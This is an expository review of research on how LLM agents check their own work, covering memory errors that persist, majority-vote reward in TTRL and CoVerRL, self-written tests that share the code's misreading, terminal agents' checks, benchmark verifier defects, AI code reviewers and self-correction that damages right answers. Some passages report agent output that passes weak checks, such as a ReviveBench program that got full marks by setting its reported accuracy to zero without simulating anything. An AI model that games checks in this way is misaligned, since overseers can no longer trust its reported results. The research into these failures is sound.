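Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, the record of those actions enters memory, and the agent later derives the same rule from that record. They compared agents that stored such rules with agents that wrote new guidance for each task and then discarded it. Discarding was better in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of simulated household tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when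 it stored rules, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next gained only 3.3 points from discarding. These results support discarding the rules but don't show how much of the gain came from breaking the cycle. The agents recorded the outcomes of their tasks, so the experiment also shows that a faulty rule can persist without a false verdict.

An error can remain in an agent's memory even when its answers look right, so a verifier that reads only the answers would miss it. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in the memory of two 7-billion-parameter models and followed them over several rounds. One round later, every successfully planted error was still in memory, and targeted questions brought out most of them. The effects faded over time, but an error could disappear from ordinary answers while remaining in memory.

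### In training

Training on an error makes it harder to remove, because the error is then in the model's weights rather than in a prompt or file that someone can edit. This can happen when developers have no correct answers to train on and use the model's own judgements instead. Wrong answers that the model has accepted as correct then become training labels, and wrong answers that it gives often can too.

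*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. This can work surprisingly well even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose that 8 of 32 answers give the same wrong result, 4 are right, and the other 20 give various other wrong results. Those 20 correctly earn nothing, so 20 of the 32 rewards are right.

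Training then makes the answers more alike. Suppose 30 of the 32 answers now match the majority's wrong result, one is right, and one is wrong in a different way. Only one of the 32 rewards is then correct. Pan and colleagues call this the *consensus trap*. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of correct rewards under TTRL fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed around 70%. Since a correct label always gives correct rewards, the fall must have come from the questions with wrong labels. A rough calculation puts the share of correct rewards on those questions at about 83% before the fall and 33% after it.

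Their alternative, CoVerRL, has one model act as both actor and verifier, and trains it in both roles:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a question, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks solutions that reached this answer. The question stays in the training set only if most of the verdicts are favourable.
3. The model learns to accept solutions with the majority answer and to reject one with the least common answer. It trains on equal numbers of verdicts of each kind.
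4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model revises it and earns a reward if the new answer matches the label.

The majority answer is right more often than the least common one, so the verifier learns something about sound reasoning from these labels even though some are wrong. It can then reject some questions on which the majority is wrong.

Pan and colleagues trained three small models on maths problems. In the table, accuracy is the average over three maths benchmarks and GPQA, after the model has checked its answer and had one chance to revise it. The last column shows how often the model correctly judged its own solutions on MATH-500.

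| Model | Accuracy with TTRL | Accuracy with CoVerRL | Correct verdicts before and after CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0% | 38.7% | 55.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.4% | 35.3% | 57.0% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 45.8% | 54.0% → 86.5% |

First answers also improved, by 2.7 to 3.8 points over TTRL, so the gain didn't come only from the extra revision. With an untrained verifier, Qwen3-1.7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 was 64.6% instead of 71.9%, and revision did not raise accuracy.

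The verifier still passed many errors. During the training of Qwen3-1.7B, the share of wrong solutions it rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of right ones throughout. Its *J* therefore rose from about 0.17 to 0.45, but its false acceptance rate was just over 50% even at the end. When at least about a fifth of the solutions agreed on an answer, it caught only about 40% of the wrong ones.

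Balancing favourable and unfavourable examples was essential. Pan and colleagues also combined majority labels with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its work, without balancing the examples. The verifier learned to reject almost everything, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also found that removing the written reasoning from CoVerRL's verification step shortened the verdicts to a single sentence and made them less accurate.

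Under CoVerRL, nearly 88% of Qwen3-1.7B's labels were correct by the end of training. The other 12% or so were wrong answers that had won the vote and passed the model's own check, and training continued to reward them. The method has no outside source of correct answers, so a wrong answer can remain in the training labels if the model consistently produces it and accepts it when checking.

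## When agents check their work with tests and commands

Coding agents can run what they write, which gives them information from outside the model. If a program crashes or a file is missing, the agent gets an error regardless of what it believes about the task. But a test also needs an input and an expected result. When the agent chooses both, it relies on the same interpretation of the task that it used to write the code, so the test can repeat the code's mistake.

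### When code and test share a misreading

Suppose a shop tells an agent that "delivery is free on orders of £50 or more". The agent reads this as "more than £50", then writes a Python function and three tests:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total > 50

assert free_delivery(60)
assert not free_delivery(40)
assert not free_delivery(50)
```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. All three tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly £50 will wrongly pay for delivery. The first two tests would also pass with correct code, so they can't reveal the error. The third checks the one amount where the code is wrong, but its expected result is wrong too. The computer did the comparison correctly, and would have caught a crash or a typing error, but it has no access to the rule the shop intended.

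The third test also makes the error harder to remove. If someone later corrects `>` to `>=`, that test fails, and an agent that trusts its tests may undo the correction.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two things made from the same interpretation fail on the same inputs. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misreading, for example from the first agent's code or reasoning. The paper also describes how an agent that hasn't misread anything can write correct code but test only the behaviour it had in mind. A later change can then break the untested behaviour without failing a test.

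### What ten terminal agents did after their first solution

Terminal agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's command line. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often these agents catch their own errors. They ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1. All ten used Terminus-2, a simple scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Its basic prompt doesn't tell the model to check its work.

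To judge a check, the researchers needed to know whether the solution was right at the moment the agent checked it. They worked this out in four steps:

1. Three language models read the log of each run and marked the command that completed the agent's first full solution. The solution could be wrong, but it had to attempt the whole task.
2. The same models labelled the first round of checks after that point, up to the first repair. The checks could expose an error, expose none, or give no usable result. The researchers settled most disagreements by majority vote.
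3. The researchers started a fresh copy of the environment and replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point.
4. The benchmark's official tests graded the replayed solution. They also graded the solution at the end of the run.

The replay gave a valid grade in 98% of cases. The labels are less certain, because the three models were right about 77% to 87% of the time before voting on 20 runs with human-corrected labels.

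In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof in Coq, a proof assistant. The compiler rejected the agent's first complete proof and reported an error at the faulty line. The agent rewrote that step, and the new proof compiled. The agent chose to run this check, but Coq's rules determined what would pass.

Agents checked their first solution in 99.53% of cases. The checks flagged 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the right ones. This gives a *J* of about 0.52, compared with about 0.10 for the medical verifiers of Jin and colleagues. Of the flagged solutions, 92.65% were wrong.

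A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right. This was partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of every 100, about 32 were right and 68 were wrong, and the checks passed about 29 of the right ones and 26 of the wrong ones.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
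|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
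| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |

The four strongest models detected a smaller share of their own errors than the six Qwen models did. Lu and colleagues suggested that the errors a stronger model leaves may be harder to detect, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that the four check less carefully. They were much better than the Qwen models at repairing the errors they detected. On average, the ten models repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

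Despite the missed errors, the agents' average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 57.3% after the first complete solution, and every model gained at least 14.6 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from ordinary further work, since the first complete solution could be a draft the agent already meant to improve. Luo and colleagues did not compare these agents with ones that continued working without checks.

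Agents also corrected some errors that their first check had missed. By a rough calculation from the table's figures, repairs of errors that the first check exposed account for only 18 or 19 of the 25.4 points. Most of the rest must come from later repairs of errors that it missed. Of every 100 runs, about 18 ended wrong after the first check missed the error, and about 24 ended wrong even though the first check had exposed it. These estimates suggest that failed repair left more wrong final solutions than missed errors did, but they ignore right solutions that the agents later broke and treat the few runs without a gradable first solution like the others.

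Two of the labelling rules affect how to read these results. A command that only confirms that a file exists counts as a check, so the 99.53% includes some very weak ones. An error also counts as detected if it is visible in the command's output, even if the agent doesn't notice it at first. The agents may therefore have noticed fewer than 61.43% of their errors, and some of the failed repairs may be errors they overlooked. (A training method that Luo and colleagues propose, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's checks and repairs, also raised success rates.)

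### How much a passing self-written test shows

Agents often write new tests for the code they have just produced. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, compared the results of these tests with those of hidden tests. In stages where some agents finished with their own tests passing and others with them failing, the hidden-test pass rate was 52.9% for the first group and 47.9% for the second, a difference of only five points.

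A test for a new feature should fail before the feature exists. If it already passes on the starting code, it isn't testing the feature. Running the test before implementing the feature would show this, but agents did so in only 23 of the 321 cases that *FeatureArc* examined.

Errors that the agents' checks missed usually stayed in the program as the agents built on it. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice its earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing whether the previous stage had failed or succeeded, as one would expect if it usually didn't know about the failure.

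*TDD-Agent* (2026) examines an agent that writes tests and code together and can revise either one. When a test fails, the agent has to decide which is wrong. It might break correct code to satisfy a bad test, or drop a good test to keep bad code, but this happened in fewer than 10% of the failed cases. In most failures, the final code passed all the agent's tests but failed the held-out ones. The agent received feedback only from its own tests, so nothing prompted it to fix defects those tests didn't exercise.

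### Tests that confirm an existing bug

Some tests are designed to record what code currently does. Older test generators such as EvoSuite run the code and store its output as the expected result, as *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains. These tests reveal later changes in behaviour, but they can't find a bug that is already there, because the expected result includes its effects. A language model that reads the code before writing tests can produce tests with the same limitation, even if nobody intended it.

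In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much seeing faulty code affects the tests written for it. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini write ten solutions to each task in three sets of programming problems. They kept the programs that ran but gave wrong output, then compared tests written with and without the faulty code in view.

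Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Both percentages are low partly because the researchers excluded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Both would probably be higher for ordinary bugs.

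The 11-point gap shows that models write worse tests after seeing faulty code. But the independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults. Some may have been based on the same misreading as the code, while others may not have included an input that exposed the fault. The overall detection rates don't show how many faults were missed for each reason.

Another 2026 AI study also suggests that working from the requirement helps. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected results for ten real Java bugs from a plain-language requirement, without seeing the code. These expected results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the existing program. The study shows that this is possible, but ten bugs are too few to show how reliably it works.

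Tests can also confirm an agent's beliefs about parts of a system that the tests never run. Programmers often replace a database or a payment service with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prepared answers. If a payment service reports amounts in pence but the agent believes it uses pounds, the agent can make the same mistake in both the code and the mock, and the test will pass. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined over 1.2 million code changes from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks to tests than other contributors were. It did not establish how many of those mocks were inappropriate.

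Other tests run the code but don't check enough of what it does. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared generated tests that ran successfully with reference tests. For coding agents, 67% of failures in Java and 82% in Python were errors in checking how the code used its mocks, the stand-ins for real dependencies. Missing checks alone accounted for more than 44% of failures in each language. Without such a check, a test can pass even if the code never calls the service it is supposed to use.

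Existing software projects also have tests with weak expected results. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) studied bugs in the software libraries that run language models. In 25.90% of cases, the existing tests executed every faulty line but did not reveal the bug because their expected results were missing or incorrect. Full code coverage therefore doesn't show that tests would detect a wrong result.

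### Checks that the agent did not write

A check from another source is less likely to share the agent's misreading, but it can contain a different one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can write a verifier before anyone has attempted the task. The models had the task and its starting environment, but no solution, official tests or earlier attempts.

The researchers ran eight agent systems on the same model, GLM-5.2, and compared the resulting verifiers with official ones. Their own system, Veritas, adds a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing checks. Its verifiers agreed most closely with the official verdicts on all four benchmarks scored by programs.

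Even so, Veritas rejected much of the correct work. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and those from the seven other systems accepted between 30% and 42%. The verifiers were much better at rejecting bad work. Veritas rejected 97% of runs that did nothing and 89% of cut or damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected. These figures count a missing verdict as a mistake, but Veritas failed to give a verdict on only 7 of 189 solutions.

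An airline task shows how a verifier can reject correct answers. A customer asked to use all her free baggage allowance. The agent that made the booking knew the airline's policy, which gave her one free bag. Claude Code had to write the verifier without seeing the policy and assumed she had no free bags, so the verifier rejected the correct booking.

If the same agent had made that assumption for both the booking and the verifier, the two would have matched and the error would have passed. Because they had separate authors, the mistake caused a mismatch instead. This may be why self-written tests tend to miss errors, while tests written by others often reject correct answers.

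A verifier can avoid guessing the answer by constructing a test case with a known answer. In one task, agents had to write a program that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. A plain system's verifier used only recordings of the undamaged plate and checked that the program returned a point somewhere on it, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre. The Veritas verifier altered the recordings to imitate damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm. It rejected the placeholder, which was 5.7 cm off.

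Zhang and colleagues also audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks and found that these more often made the opposite mistake. The table lists some of the defects they confirmed by running a solution.

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accepted a run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a reference solution with one section of changes removed |
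| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accepted a damaged output that broke a requirement |

One official verifier for a survival analysis only searched the program's text for five patterns. It passed a program that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

The contrast between generated and official verifiers partly results from how the researchers tested them. They wrote some of the wrong solutions for the official verifiers after reading the verifiers' source code, so those solutions targeted the verifiers' weak points. They tested the generated verifiers on cruder errors, such as an empty run or a shortened file. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts may be harder to judge, so generated verifiers could accept more wrong answers in practice.

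In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern in their own verifiers. Their benchmark, ReviveBench, asks agents to restore old scientific software or rebuild engineering programs from specifications. An audit of its hidden verifiers found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused the verifiers to reject correct work, and only two caused them to accept wrong work.

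How the defects were found probably explains much of this difference. In all but one of the 28 cases, the researchers noticed a discrepancy and at first blamed the model. An unexpected failure gives people a reason to investigate, but a false acceptance looks like a success. In their audit, Zhang and colleagues searched for false acceptances by running solutions known to be wrong. Neither count measures how often these verifiers would misjudge ordinary attempts.

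The more serious false acceptance in ReviveBench involved fluid simulation. A 134-line program received full marks without simulating anything. It copied formulas from the specification and set an accuracy figure to zero, the ideal value. The verifier used this reported figure when it should have calculated its own from the program's output. Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the task's exact checks had shown real simulation ability. The three strongest models had written real simulations, but the task did not require them to.

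The other false acceptance happened because the verifier gave full marks to any program that succeeded on at least 90% of cases. Succeeding on 12 of 13 circuits was therefore enough, even though the thirteenth had a proven error. Allowing a few misses can make sense for approximate measurements, but one counterexample proves a circuit wrong.

ReviveBench also contained a human-made version of the free-delivery problem. In some tasks, the researchers generated the expected answers with their own reference program and used that same program to test the verifier. The verifier and the program always agreed, even when the program implemented the specification incorrectly. The researchers found one such error only after three models produced identical logs that differed from the reference by one step. Their remedy is to work out some expected answers by hand.

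Agreement among models did not always mean the reference was wrong. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the expected answer, but the reference was right. The answers differed because one part of the benchmark repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it and the other did not. Liu and colleagues therefore treat agreement among models as a reason to investigate, since models can share an error.

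### AI reviewers of AI-written code

Many software teams now have a second model review an agent's code before they accept it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected a large set of these reviews from public projects. It can't measure how many defects the reviewers missed, because neither the true defects nor the models involved are known. Counting a reviewer's comments doesn't solve this, because the count includes unfounded objections as well as real defects.

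In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured missed defects using 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes an agent system with this kind of review step. Stronger tests and a manual recheck of the labels had classified 55 of the changes as wrong and 35 as right.

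Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests, but could not access the internet, the official fix or the stronger tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
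| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

High effort reduced false acceptance for all three models, although the difference for Sonnet was not statistically reliable. The reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every combination of model and effort. Across all nine combinations, they accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected right ones in 27 of 315 (9%).

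These are rates for errors that had already passed one set of tests, so they should be worse than the rates for AI-written code in general. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger tests reject about 17% of the Django changes that pass the original ones. At the average error rates above, a review would reduce the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 17% to about 11%, so a team would still accept many of the defects its tests had missed.

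The stronger tests may be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not require what the failed test checks. Some of the reviewers' false acceptances may therefore have been based on reasonable readings of the request. Without these 32 changes, the data no longer support the conclusion that high effort reduces false acceptance.

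## When the verifier rejects right answers and revision damages them

The Claude models that reviewed changes to Django accepted wrong changes far more often than they rejected right ones. A stricter verifier accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. After each of those false rejections, the actor may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the verifier then accepts the new answer, the loop locks in an error introduced by the revision.

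### How a loop creates an error and then accepts it

In the earlier clinic example, the clinic had to pay for 46 days. Suppose the actor gets this right at the first attempt.

| Round | Candidate | Verdict and explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 days (29 in March, 17 in April) | Incorrect: 31 − 3 = 28, and 28 + 17 = 45 | Revise |
| 2 | 45 days (28 + 17) | Correct: 28 + 17 = 45 | Stop, return 45 |

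Both verdicts are wrong because of the same faulty subtraction. A verifier that has reached its own wrong answer tends to reject the right one and accept whatever matches its mistake. If the errors were independent, the chance of this sequence would be ρ₁βρ₀, the product of the rates of false rejection, damage and false acceptance. With the values from the earlier worked example (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), that is 0.8%. A shared cause could make the sequence much more likely.

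Whether a stricter verifier helps depends on how many answers start out right and how often revision breaks them. The table compares two hypothetical verifiers in a loop that stops at the first acceptance and has no round limit. The lenient one accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The strict one accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones. Both have a discrimination (*J*) of 0.5, and with either one the actor repairs 30% of the wrong answers it revises.

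| Right at the start | Damage rate (β) | Right at the end, lenient verifier | Right at the end, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.2 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| 75% | 0.8 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 91.0% | 86.2% |

A strict verifier helps when a quarter of the answers start out wrong. When only 5% do, it makes almost no difference with a careful actor and lowers the score by nearly five points with a careless one. In that last case, about 14 of every 100 tasks end with an accepted wrong answer, and 12 of those started with a right answer.

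### Self-correction without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of this kind of damage in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model relies only on its own review to correct its answer. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its prompt. It did this for up to two rounds on maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA.

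The researchers also ran a version in which the ground truth ended the loop as soon as an answer was right.

| Model and questions | First answer right | Right after two rounds | Right when the ground truth stopped the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
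| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 36.5% | not reported |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 36.5% | not reported |

Because the ground truth determined when to stop revising, the model never revised a right answer, so the loop could not lower accuracy. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction with this setup. Huang and colleagues found that the gains vanished when the ground truth was not used.

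The procedure had no separate verdict, so it doesn't give a false rejection rate. But GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, and it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to judge its own reasoning. They add that the wrong options on CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may push it towards one of them.

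Some of the drops in these experiments are too small to mean much. Every model except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% on GSM8K, a difference of three questions, and from 84.0% to 83.0% on CommonSenseQA, a difference of two.

The wording of the review prompt strongly affected Llama-2's accuracy. After one round on GSM8K, accuracy was 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" and 58.0% when it asked the model to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the first wording did better, at 37.5% versus 24.0%. Every wording lowered accuracy on both datasets.

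The effect of self-correction also depends on the prompt for the first answer. On CommonGen-Hard, a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts, because the model received some of the instructions only at the feedback stage. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

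Other researchers disputed the general conclusion. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that the ability exists and cites work in which revision corrected more answers than it damaged. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues took a narrower view in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They found that the bad results came from models' poor ability to find their mistakes, rather than an inability to correct known ones. A rejection may do harm even without a convincing reason, since *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that models performed worse after a user challenged their answers.

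### GPT-4 as the judge of its own solutions

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured the verdicts separately. They had presented preliminary results at a workshop in 2023, and the model was GPT-4 from June of that year. It acted as both actor and verifier for up to 15 rounds on 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
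- In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that no two connected points match.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the names obscured.

For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a *sound* verifier, a program that applies the puzzle's rules and makes no mistakes. In the runs in the last column, the only feedback the actor received was that its solution was wrong.

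| Task | False rejection | False acceptance | *J* | First answer right | Right with GPT-4 as verifier | Right with a sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 0.69 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | −0.02 | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 0.66 | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 4% | 0% | 10% |

The *J* values are calculated from the two error rates. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, valid or not, so its verdicts carried almost no information. They were still correct 72% and 80% of the time, because most of the test solutions were invalid. Stechly and colleagues report that the loop rejected most answers on these two tasks and then ran out of rounds on later, worse ones, so errors of this kind aren't locked in.

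Blocksworld shows that self-checking can help when the verdicts are informative. The Game of 24 result is harder to interpret because the fall from 5% to 3% is only two puzzles, but a verifier with a *J* of 0.69 might have been expected to help. False acceptance may explain why it didn't. The actor rarely found a solution, and at a false acceptance rate of 10.4% per check, 15 independent checks would accept about 81% of the wrong answers it never repaired.

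GPT-4 also gave the actor bad reasons for its rejections. Its comments on graph colourings cited connections that didn't exist. When it checked Game of 24 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it sometimes got the arithmetic right and still rejected the answer.

The sound verifier improved results on all four tasks. It can't reject a valid solution, so the loop always keeps a right first answer. Most of the remaining gain came from having more attempts. When the researchers repeated the original prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, until the sound verifier accepted an answer, the success rates were 28%, 40%, 68% and 9%. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, telling the actor about the first error in its plan raised success from 60% to 87%.

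### Changing how strict the verifier is

The February 2026 study *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters on six sets of maths, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its reasoning in separate steps and then checked its answer. If it rejected the answer, it looked for the first wrong step and started again from there. The researchers varied the strictness of the check directly by trying four rules for rejecting an answer.

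| The answer goes back if | False acceptance | False rejection | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a single check rejects it | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| at least one of nine checks rejects it | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| most of nine checks reject it | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| all nine checks reject it | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Under every rule, revision broke a larger share of right answers than it fixed of wrong ones. The most lenient rule caught 35% of wrong answers, and the strictest caught about 95%. But the models could not repair most of the wrong answers they caught, so the share of wrong answers fixed rose only from 3.5% to 8.1%, while the share of right answers broken rose from 6.0% to 21.4%.

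The last two columns have different denominators, so a loop with these rates could still raise accuracy if most answers started out wrong. With the single check, the loop breaks even at a starting accuracy of about 36%.

As mentioned earlier, the verifiers recognised a smaller share of right answers in later rounds, but this need not mean that their judgement changed. A right answer leaves the loop when the verifier accepts it, so the right answers in later rounds come disproportionately from questions on which the verifier has already rejected an answer. If a verifier always rejected the same 10% of right answers and accepted the rest, its false rejection rate would be 10% in the first round and 100% among the right answers that remained. The problems that lasted into later rounds were also harder.

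Initially right answers were damaged far more often when a run used up all its rounds than when the verifier eventually approved an answer. In approved runs, 2.5% of the initially right answers had become wrong, through false rejection, damage and then false acceptance, while 6.4% of the initially wrong ones had become right. In runs that used up all their rounds, where the loop returned an answer without approval, 77.4% of the initially right answers had become wrong.

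The losses were also concentrated in a few of the 48 combinations of model and question set. With a single check per round, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME competition problems fell from 61% to 30%, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 65% to 46%. Averaged over all 48 combinations, the published accuracies before and after self-correction differ by less than one percentage point.

### When the revision itself does the damage

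Wu and colleagues measured damage in loops that revised every answer in every round, regardless of the verifier's verdict. All the actors were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the stress tests mentioned earlier, only the actor received an altered question, so an actor that solved the altered question correctly would replace a right answer to the original question with a wrong one.

In the six-round test described earlier, accuracy rose from 45% to 87%, then fell to 12% once the actor received altered questions. The rise was also largely a product of the test's design, because a 256-token limit cut many of the first answers short and the early revisions completed them. In a comparison run that sampled fresh answers with the same budget, accuracy stayed between 47% and 85%. Wu and colleagues conclude that repeated rewriting caused the collapse, but this follows only if the comparison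 run also used the altered questions.

The table shows what five rounds of revision did in seven settings. The damage rate is from the first round.

| Setting | Verifier's *J* | Damage rate | Right before revision | Right after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.39 | 2.0% | 74.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.46 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 90.9% | 87.5% | 7.5% |
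| GSM8K altered, Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 86.2% | 50.7% | 4.7% |
| GSM8K altered, Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 93.8% | 80.3% | 5.7% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.77 | 61.7% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| BFCL single call, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 61.5% | 81.2% | 37.2% |

The one setting that improved had a mediocre verifier, but its actor almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On MATH-500, the verifier was much better, yet accuracy still collapsed. Wu and colleagues don't label the MATH-500 and BFCL runs as stress tests, so heavy damage may not require an altered question. Repeatedly asking a small model to rewrite answers that are already right may be enough.

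In another GSM8K run, the verifier was the same reasoning-scoring model as on MATH-500, here with a *J* of 0.805. Five revisions still cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. The actor, Qwen2.5-3B, changed only 2% of right answers to wrong ones in the ordinary GSM8K setting, so this run probably used altered questions as well. The loop ignored the verdicts, so good verdicts couldn't protect right answers, and the run doesn't show that accuracy would collapse in a loop that followed them.

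On the altered GSM8K questions with Qwen2.5-3B, 70.0% of answers were right before any revision and 11.6% were right after five forced rounds. When the loop instead stopped once more than half of eight checks accepted the answer, it ended with 69.0% right. Even a verifier with a *J* of 0.46 kept the actor from revising most of the right answers.

On 55% of the same 500 problems, the actor at some point turned a right answer into a wrong one, and a majority of the eight checks accepted the wrong answer in 24% of these revisions. The verifier therefore approved a new error on roughly 13 of every 100 problems. This figure overstates the risk for a loop that stops once the verifier accepts an answer, because the verifier would have accepted many of the right answers before the actor could change them.

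### Why studies disagree about the main error

Jin and colleagues' medical verifiers accepted 71% of wrong answers and rejected about 19% of right ones. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 6.5% of wrong solutions but rejected 95.8% of right ones. Neither distinguished right answers from wrong ones well. They differed mainly in their default verdict, which several things can change.

Verification error rates differ between models even on the same task. In stress tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 72.5% of wrong GSM8K answers and rejected 4.8% of right ones, while Llama-3-8B accepted 35.8% of wrong answers and rejected 60.9% of right ones. Each model judged its own answers, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the judging.

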